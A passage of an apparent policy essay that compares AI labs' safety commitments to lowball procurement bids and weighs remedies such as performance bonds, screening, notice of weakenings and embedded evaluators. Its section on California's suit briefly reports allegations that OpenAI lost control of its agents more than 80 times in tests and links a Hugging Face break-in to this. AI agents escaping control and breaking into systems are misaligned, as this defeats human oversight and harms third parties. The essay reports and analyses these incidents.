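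OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted "any lawful use" and tied its limits to existing laws, which the Pentagon interprets. Days later, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment stating that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The backlash is a simpler explanation for the change than a plan to win the work on permissive terms and tighten them later, although the sequence resembles a lowball bid. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

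The dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about the thresholds in a safety framework, but it shows that a government buyer can make a promise more expensive to keep. In the earlier model, *C* would include lost contracts. If a developer loosened a commitment under such pressure, changed circumstances would explain it better than underbidding. Altman told employees he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted, so a company that refused could also lose work to a more flexible competitor.

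Anthropic's refusal is evidence of good faith about those two limits, because it kept them despite severe consequences. It refused three days after publishing the policy that dropped its promise to pause. A company's willingness to accept such consequences for one promise may therefore be little evidence of whether it will keep another.

The government does not have a single view of safety either. In February the Pentagon wanted a model with fewer restrictions, and by June the White House wanted to test models for dangerous cyber abilities before release. An official can want both, since a military may want to use a powerful model freely and still keep it from criminals. But the public cannot assume that a government buyer will defend every safeguard. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so if a contract required a developer to remove a safeguard that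 its framework promised, California might be unable to enforce the promise.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. He had announced an investigation in August. In late September he subpoenaed OpenAI for information (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

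The heading of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and carried on despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

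Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he is also seeking $2,500 per violation. It would take 400 violations to equal the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, so the total penalty depends heavily on how the court counts them.

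OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

If Bonta wins, companies could become liable for misleading safety promises wherever they make them, including in blog posts and voluntary policies. Moving a promise out of the compliance document would then protect a company less. California's unfair competition law does not generally require proof that a company meant to deceive, so the state could win without showing that OpenAI had planned to break its word, and a win would not establish that OpenAI had underbid.

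OpenAI's internal documents could reveal more than the verdict. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages, and a judge could order the company to hand over more. Those records might show what OpenAI's staff believed about its safeguards when the company was making its assurances.

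## Contract designs that resist lowballing

California's suit against OpenAI seeks penalties after the fact. Buyers of roads and power lines have also tried to stop lowball bids before signing a contract. They ask bidders for money in advance, reject bids that look too low, favour suppliers with a good record, or limit how far the terms can change later. Each method has drawbacks for the buyer and would need changes to work for a safety commitment.

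### Performance bonds

A performance bond is money that a contractor forfeits if it does not finish the job. The contractor usually gets the bond from a surety, a company that guarantees the money in return for a premium. Because the surety may have to pay, it has reason to reject weak firms and to watch the ones it accepts.

Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022), in *Supplier selection and contract enforcement*, studied US government contracts from 2005 to 2015, using variation in the contract size above which construction projects need a bond. Bonds reduced delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%. After premiums, this saved about 4% of the budget for federal construction projects. The researchers found some evidence that sureties helped both by choosing better firms and by monitoring them.

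Bonds matter most for firms that have little to lose. A firm near bankruptcy can bid very low because it will not bear the full loss if the job goes badly. *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2004) shows that bonds reduce such bids and sometimes eliminate them. According to *Procurement and accidents*, heavier penalties after the event can make the problem worse. A firm that would go bankrupt anyway ignores the extra penalty and underbids rivals that factor it into their bids. A bond avoids this because somebody has already set the money aside.

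A developer could deposit money with a trustee, who would give it to charity if the developer released an AI model above a named threshold without named safeguards. In the earlier example, a developer gains 30 by making a promise, which has a 50% chance of coming due, and loses 20 if it breaks it. A deposit of 80 raises the loss from breaking the promise to 100. A developer that would lose 100 by keeping the promise now has an expected loss of 50, which is more than the 30 it would gain, so it does not promise. One that would lose only 40 by keeping it has an expected loss of 20, so it makes the promise and keeps it.

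| Cost of keeping the promise | No bond | Bond of 45 | Bond of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Promises, but breaks it if it comes due | Promises and keeps it | Promises and keeps it |
| 100, and the developer knows it | Promises, but breaks it if it comes due | Does not promise | Does not promise |
| 100, but the developer expects 15 | Promises, breaks it and ends up 10 ahead | Promises, breaks it and ends up 35 behind | Promises, keeps it and ends up 70 behind |

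Making promises more credible therefore means getting fewer or smaller ones. A bond of 45 already deters the deliberate underbidder, since breaking the promise would then cost 65, or 32.5 on average. The larger bond changes the outcome only for a developer like Beech, which promised in good faith but misjudged the cost and must now keep its word at a heavy loss. Whether that is worth doing depends on how dangerous the model is. Calveras and colleagues similarly think that the American practice in construction of requiring cover above 100% of the price can be excessive.

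The developer that would lose 40 has a reason to avoid the bond too. It expects to gain 10 with the bond and 20 without it, because it would lose little by breaking an unsecured promise. It would volunteer for the bond only if readers gave less credit to unsecured promises. If an unsecured promise brought in 15 instead of 30, the developer would expect to gain 5 from it and would prefer the bond.

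The size of the bond needed is a practical obstacle. Keeping a promise to pause could cost a leading developer months of revenue, so a bond large enough to deter it from breaking that promise would run to billions of dollars. ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value* reports that bond requirements on very large American projects have priced out potential bidders. Some states responded by requiring bonds for as little as a quarter of the project's cost, which backfired on Indiana's I-69 highway.

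A trustee also needs to know when to pay out. It could apply xAI's old limit on lying, which was a number, but OpenAI's rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk would be hard to apply. Someone other than the developer would also have to judge whether a model had reached the threshold, because the developer could keep its money by deciding that it had not.

Promises with dates are easier to enforce. Construction contracts often include liquidated damages, a fixed sum, agreed in advance, for each day of delay, so the buyer doesn't have to prove what the delay cost. If xAI had agreed to pay $1 million for each day its full framework was late, it would have owed about $100 million by August 2025. But a contractor can simply pay the daily rate whenever delay is worth more. A developer might also rush out a poor report to avoid the charge.

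### Screening offers that look too good

According to Decarolis (2013), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, Italy first responded to lowball bids by requiring larger deposits from firms that won public works contracts with unusually deep discounts. It later replaced the deposits with a formula that automatically rejected the deepest discounts. The formula set a cut-off somewhat above the average discount and awarded the contract to the firm whose discount was just below it.

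Firms then had more reason to guess what the others would guess than to work out their own costs. Some colluded, and after one case became public in 2003, the city of Turin and the surrounding county went back to choosing the lowest price. Officials in both places could still reject a bid they thought unreliable, but only after examining it.

Decarolis compared the two with similar authorities that had kept the formula. In the city, the average winning discount grew by 13% of the maximum price the authority would pay, but cost overruns grew by 6%. Delays grew by 28% of the job's planned length. The county's discount grew by only 8%. Its overruns and delays grew about a third as much as the city's, and those increases were too small to distinguish from chance.

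The county spent more time checking its bids, which delayed its awards. After overruns, the city had saved about 7% and the county about 6%, so on these rough figures, checking got the county more punctual work for little extra money. Across his study, Decarolis found that renegotiation used up at least half of the savings from lower bids, and that screening prevented this but reduced the initial savings by a third.

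A screen for AI pledges would flag any that seem too strict for a company to afford. Before accepting a pledge, a government could ask each company for a confidential estimate of what keeping it would cost and a list of the staff and equipment set aside for it. When OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research, a reviewer could have asked for a schedule showing which chips the researchers would get and when. Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and a reviewer could have asked to see its plan for doing so.

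This would most help a company that is honestly too optimistic. A reviewer who told Beech that its estimate of 15 should be nearer 100 would save it from making a promise it could not keep. A company that underbids deliberately could submit a false estimate, but that would leave a written record, and researchers now lack this kind of evidence about companies' expectations.

Screening by formula would probably fail for AI safety commitments, as it did for public procurement in Italy. Decarolis (2017) estimates in *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* that the average-based rule misses the lowest bidder about two-thirds of the time. An index that marked down any promise much stricter than the industry average would similarly encourage developers to copy one another and penalise a developer whose safeguards really were cheaper.

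### Rewarding a good record

A buyer that will need more work later can use future contracts to reward good performance. Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water around Rome, did this in 2007 after fatal accidents on its electricity contracts. Its engineers began marking 136 items at each work site, from materials to safety equipment, as pass or fail. Acea then announced that future auctions would base 75% of a firm's score on price and 25% on its record in these checks.

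Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) found in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* that firms passed 25% of the checks before Acea announced its new scoring rule. They passed more than 80% before the first auction under the rule, and about 90% for the rest of the decade. Blackouts became rarer and shorter than at comparable utilities. Acea paid almost nothing extra, because firms with good records now competed with firms with low costs, which reduced their profits. The suppliers objected strongly, and Acea eventually dropped the rule.

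A government could score AI developers in much the same way when it buys their models. Suppose an agency uses Acea's weights. Larch's model earns 80 points for quality and price, but Larch has kept few promises and gets 40 for its record. A rival earns 72 for quality and price and 90 for its record. The rival wins by 76.5 to 70, despite its lower score for quality and price.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* checks whether companies kept their 2023 pledges. It recommends that future pledges state what evidence would show that a company has kept them, fit the company's business, and require something like a public report after six months.

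Acea's suppliers improved most on the items that carried the most weight, which is useful if the weights are right. A developer would likewise concentrate on whatever the agency counted. It could also protect its score by promising only easy things, so the agency would have to give more credit for hard promises. A more basic problem is that Acea could inspect ordinary work all the time, whereas a promise to pause may come due once in several years. A good record on routine promises, such as publishing reports on time, is therefore little evidence that a company would keep its most expensive ones, such as stopping training.

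### Limits on changing the terms

European procurement law limits how much a buyer and supplier can change a contract after the award. Under the version the Czech Republic adopted in 2016, they may not make a "substantial" change, such as one that would have let different firms compete if it had been in the original terms. A change to a construction contract must also be worth less than 15% of the original price, and all changes together may not raise the price by more than 30%. Beyond those limits, the buyer generally has to hold a new competition.

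A Czech reform made it easier to renegotiate public contracts. Previously, a buyer whose contractor ran into extra costs had to start a new competition or use an emergency procedure that officials mostly avoided. De Jaegher, Šoltés and Titl (2023), in *Easing Renegotiation Rules in Public Procurement*, found that within about a year of the reform, firms and buyers were renegotiating around 40% of new construction contracts. Winning bids fell by about 3% of a project's estimated value, as firms no longer needed to allow for every unexpected cost. But final prices were the same as before the reform, because the extra payments cancelled out the lower bids.

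Buyers did pay more for one group of contracts, those awarded in the year before the reform. The winning firms had bid as though the terms were fixed, then found that they could renegotiate. This unexpected renegotiation raised what buyers paid by 1.5% to 2.2% of the contracts' estimated value.

Many readers of Anthropic's first policy also took its promise to pause as fixed. They can learn to trust later promises less, as Czech buyers learned to expect renegotiation. But competition partly compensated the Czech buyers through lower bids, and the public gets no similar benefit when a developer weakens a commitment.

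The unchanged prices may not be entirely reassuring, because firms that had often renegotiated before the reform seem to have won a larger share of contracts after it. De Jaegher and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, and they found no significant drop in the winners' productivity. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if easier renegotiation favours firms that are good at it.

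A developer could adopt such a limit by naming the most important parts of its framework, such as its thresholds and its duty to halt, and agreeing not to weaken them without an outside body's approval. It could still strengthen them freely. Percentages would mean little here, but the European test of a substantial change can be adapted so that a change counts as substantial if people who relied on the old text would not have relied on the new one.

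Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust plays part of the role of an independent approver, but it approves certain Risk Reports rather than changes to the company's safety policy. A government agency or a panel of outside experts would be more independent, though it might be slow or know too little to disagree with the company. Some revisions also tighten one part of a commitment while loosening another, and the approver would have to decide which matters more. An approval rule also doesn't cover a company that reinterprets a commitment without changing its text, as Google did by calling a public model experimental.

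### Agreeing in advance how to adjust

Many contracts include a formula for events that both sides can foresee. A contract to supply electricity may tie the price to a published index of fuel costs, so a jump in the price of coal raises the payment without negotiation.

Whether a bidder accepts a formula linking its price to future costs can indicate whether it expects to renegotiate. De Jaegher and colleagues describe research by Nicholas Ryan on power contracts in India, where firms with political connections bid low and did not link their prices to future energy costs. This made them more likely to need to renegotiate, which they expected to do successfully. An AI developer that insists on keeping discretion when a clear rule is available may likewise expect to renegotiate its commitments successfully.

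The most useful formula for a safety commitment would specify how the commitment changes in response to rivals. Anthropic's 2024 competitor clause let the company judge how close its rivals were to a threshold. A firmer clause would apply only after an independent tester had found that a rival's released model had reached the threshold and that the model's safeguards did not work. It would also state which safeguards the developer could then relax and when it had to restore them.

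Cedar, the developer whose costs rose when its rivals pushed ahead, would benefit most from a clause that releases it from its promise whenever they do so. Suppose Cedar posts a bond of 80. When the promise comes due, its rivals are equally likely to be holding back, in which case keeping the promise costs 15, or pushing ahead, in which case it costs 100. Without the clause, Cedar expects to lose 28.75 overall for a gain of 30, so the promise is barely worth making. With the clause, it expects to lose only 3.75.

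The second promise gives the public less, because the clause removes the protection when the race is most dangerous. If every developer has the same clause, one careless company can release all the others from their promises. An outside tester can also examine only the models it has access to, and a rival may use its most capable model only internally. But everyone can see in advance how much protection the promise offers, and a developer could not claim the exception unless it met the condition.

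### Promises that depend on rivals

A bond can make one developer's promise believable, but it does not necessarily change what the others do. One bond is enough for both developers in the earlier example, where each loses 20 by breaking its promise. By keeping it, each loses 15 if the other also keeps its promise and 100 if the other does not. If one of them posts a bond of 80, it will keep its promise whatever the other does. The other can count on that, so it would rather lose 15 by keeping its own promise than 20 by breaking it.

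The result depends on the other developer also having made a promise. A rival that hasn't made one can go ahead without losing anything. The bonded developer then loses 100, its rival may take its customers, and the public still faces a dangerous model. Anthropic says it fears this situation, and a larger bond would not prevent it.

A joint commitment might resist lowballing. Each developer could deposit a bond of 100 that took effect only once all the others had done the same. Each would then keep the promise regardless of what it expected the others to do, and because all of them kept it, each would lose only 15. A developer could block the arrangement by refusing to join, but the others would then not be bound either.

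Han and colleagues test a related idea in their racing model, with sanctions instead of bonds. Teams that pledge to work safely and then cheat can be slowed from 1.5 times the normal speed to half the normal speed. But a team that declines to pledge can cut corners openly without punishment.

Over much of the range where safety benefits the group but not the individual team, the most successful strategy is to agree to work safely, do so if the partner agrees too, cut corners if the partner declines, and punish a partner that cheats. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing, which is closer to what a government could offer. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheating team's public reputation might serve as the punishment, but the past three years give little reason to think it would be enough.

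They also argue that pledges can work better than punishing every team that takes risks. When the chance of disaster is below about a third, the teams do better as a group by racing, and a blanket penalty would hold them back. With pledges, they can decline to sign. However, a disaster in the model destroys only the gains of the team that caused it, while a real one could harm millions of people outside the race. Counting that harm would widen the range of risks for which safety is the better choice and weaken the case for leaving companies alone if they refuse to sign.

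The model covers only two teams at a time, although Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more. The White House's Joint Commitment has six signatories, and any sanction would need to work even if several of them broke the commitment at once. A government could impose such a sanction by refusing to buy from any company that an independent examiner found in breach.

### Making changes visible

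Bonds, scores and approvals depend on someone noticing when a commitment changes. Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. This would go further than California's duty to justify changes.

A redline would do most of what is needed, and a developer can produce one in minutes. But it may not show whether a commitment has become stronger or weaker. It didn't for two of the five changes Zhu checked in the Anthropic redline. Zhu also warns that a company could technically comply without pointing out which of the marked edits matter.

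The list would also help auditors. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its current framework will treat every unannounced weakening as the baseline. Zhu suggests that people who score frameworks should name the version they scored and rescore the framework after each revision.

A list published after the event still leaves the public no time to respond. Larch, in the earlier example, released its model four weeks before it explained the weaker rule that allowed the release. If weakenings took effect only thirty days after publication, Larch would have had to publish the rule first, and employees, customers and officials would have had a month to object. An underbidder would find it harder to drop a promise just as it came due, because it would have to announce the change before releasing the model.

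The notice requirement would not give anyone a veto. An emergency might justify a faster change, such as when a company needs to replace a faulty safeguard within hours. The rule could allow this if the company explained the emergency at once and the change expired after thirty days unless it went through the normal process. Companies could strengthen their commitments without notice.

### Evaluators inside the companies

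Outsiders can compare the texts of two commitments, but they cannot see whether a company follows either. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access so that they could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. The arrangement began in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez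 Anthropic* (2026). SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate the company.

The four embedded assessors OpenAI announced a month later also publish independently. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay that lasted until after a release could matter more than a redaction.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Testers who see only a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. They also learn little about how well a company monitors its models or responds to warnings. Apollo Research is one of OpenAI's assessors and has an interest in the idea, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

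Evaluators inside a company could also settle questions that the other designs leave open. They could tell a trustee whether a model had reached a threshold, or report that the company had begun to interpret an old rule differently. To do this, they would need a clear duty to compare the company's conduct with its framework, as well as to assess how dangerous its models are.

Before the team arrived, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not do this job because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, and is too close to the people it would examine. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

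The objection about authority is the most serious, because it means the access is itself a voluntary commitment. Anthropic could make the access harder to withdraw by signing a fixed-term contract and agreeing to pay METR in full if it ended the access early. The contract would not make METR independent, but a second evaluator with different funding and personal ties would help.

A redacted report can still be useful if readers know how the redactions affected it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no company withheld anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Every embedded evaluator could publish such a statement, and readers would learn something if a company refused to allow it.

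### When rigid terms do harm

Developers can reasonably object that many of these designs would keep bad rules in place. OpenAI was right in 2025 to change how it measured its safeguards, and a bond tied to the old method might have penalized it for the change. A bond would not have made xAI's limit on lying a better measure of danger.

Evidence from procurement gives the objection some support. De Jaegher and colleagues cite Lisa Cameron's study of American electricity contracts, which found that states with rigid purchasing rules had lower bids but more breaches of contract. Cameron attributes this to the rules selecting firms that were more likely to default. Strict rules for AI might similarly attract promises from the developers most willing to break them, unless the penalty were large enough to deter those developers.

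Freedom to renegotiate does not reliably protect honest bidders. Chang, Salmon and Saral (2013), in *Procurement Auctions with Renegotiation and Wealth Constraints*, tested renegotiation as a remedy for sellers that had misjudged their costs. It rarely worked, because a buyer has no reason to pay more to a firm that can absorb the loss and will finish anyway. Unlike these sellers, an AI developer can revise its own framework without anyone's consent, but the comparison suggests that unlimited freedom to revise is a poor way to protect honest developers.

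A better contract would make only some terms rigid. Larch could use its bond to back a promise to release a dangerous model only after outside specialists had failed to get past its filter. It could remain free to change the volunteers' laboratory task, which it might need to redesign as models improved.

Promises can also be strict but short. In the earlier model, a developer that would lose 100 by keeping its promise refuses a bond of 80 because the promise has a 50% chance of coming due. If the promise lasted one year instead of three and the chance fell to 20%, the developer would expect to lose 20, so the promise would be worth making if it still brought in more than that. At the end of the year the developer could renew the promise, change it or let it lapse, and readers would know this from the start.

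### Which design suits which problem

| Design | Deliberate underbidding | Honest optimism | Changed circumstances | Who could adopt it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of changes and advance notice | Some help | Little help | Little help | Any developer alone |
| Embedded evaluators | Some help | Some help | Little help | A developer and an evaluator |
| Adjustment clause with an outside trigger | Little help | Little help | Strong help | A developer and a tester |
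| Performance bond | Strong help | Can punish the honest | Can punish the honest | A developer and a trustee |
| Outside approval of weakenings | Some help | Some help | Some help | A developer and a willing body |
| Screening of unusually strong promises | Some help | Strong help | Little help | Governments accepting pledges |
| Scoring of past performance | Strong help for routine promises | Some help | Little help | Government buyers |
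| Joint commitment with sanctions | Some help | Little help | Strong help if rivals are the cause | Several developers, probably with a government |

A bond works best against deliberate underbidding because it removes the profit from a promise the developer plans to break. Scoring is the next best remedy, followed by outside approval. Screening works best when a developer is honestly too optimistic, because it can correct the estimate before anyone relies on it. When circumstances change, a clause with an outside trigger is the easiest remedy to arrange, but a joint commitment protects the public better because it keeps the safeguards in place.

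A developer that wants to act now could start by publishing a complete list of changes with its next revision and promising thirty days' notice of any weakening, without waiting for a rival or a law. Both steps are easy, so taking them would reveal little about whether the developer would keep a more demanding promise, but refusing them would be hard to explain. A bond on a dated promise, such as publishing a safety report by the day of release, would cost an honest developer little more than the premium. It would also test whether trustees and evaluators can apply such terms, before anyone uses a bond to secure a promise to pause.
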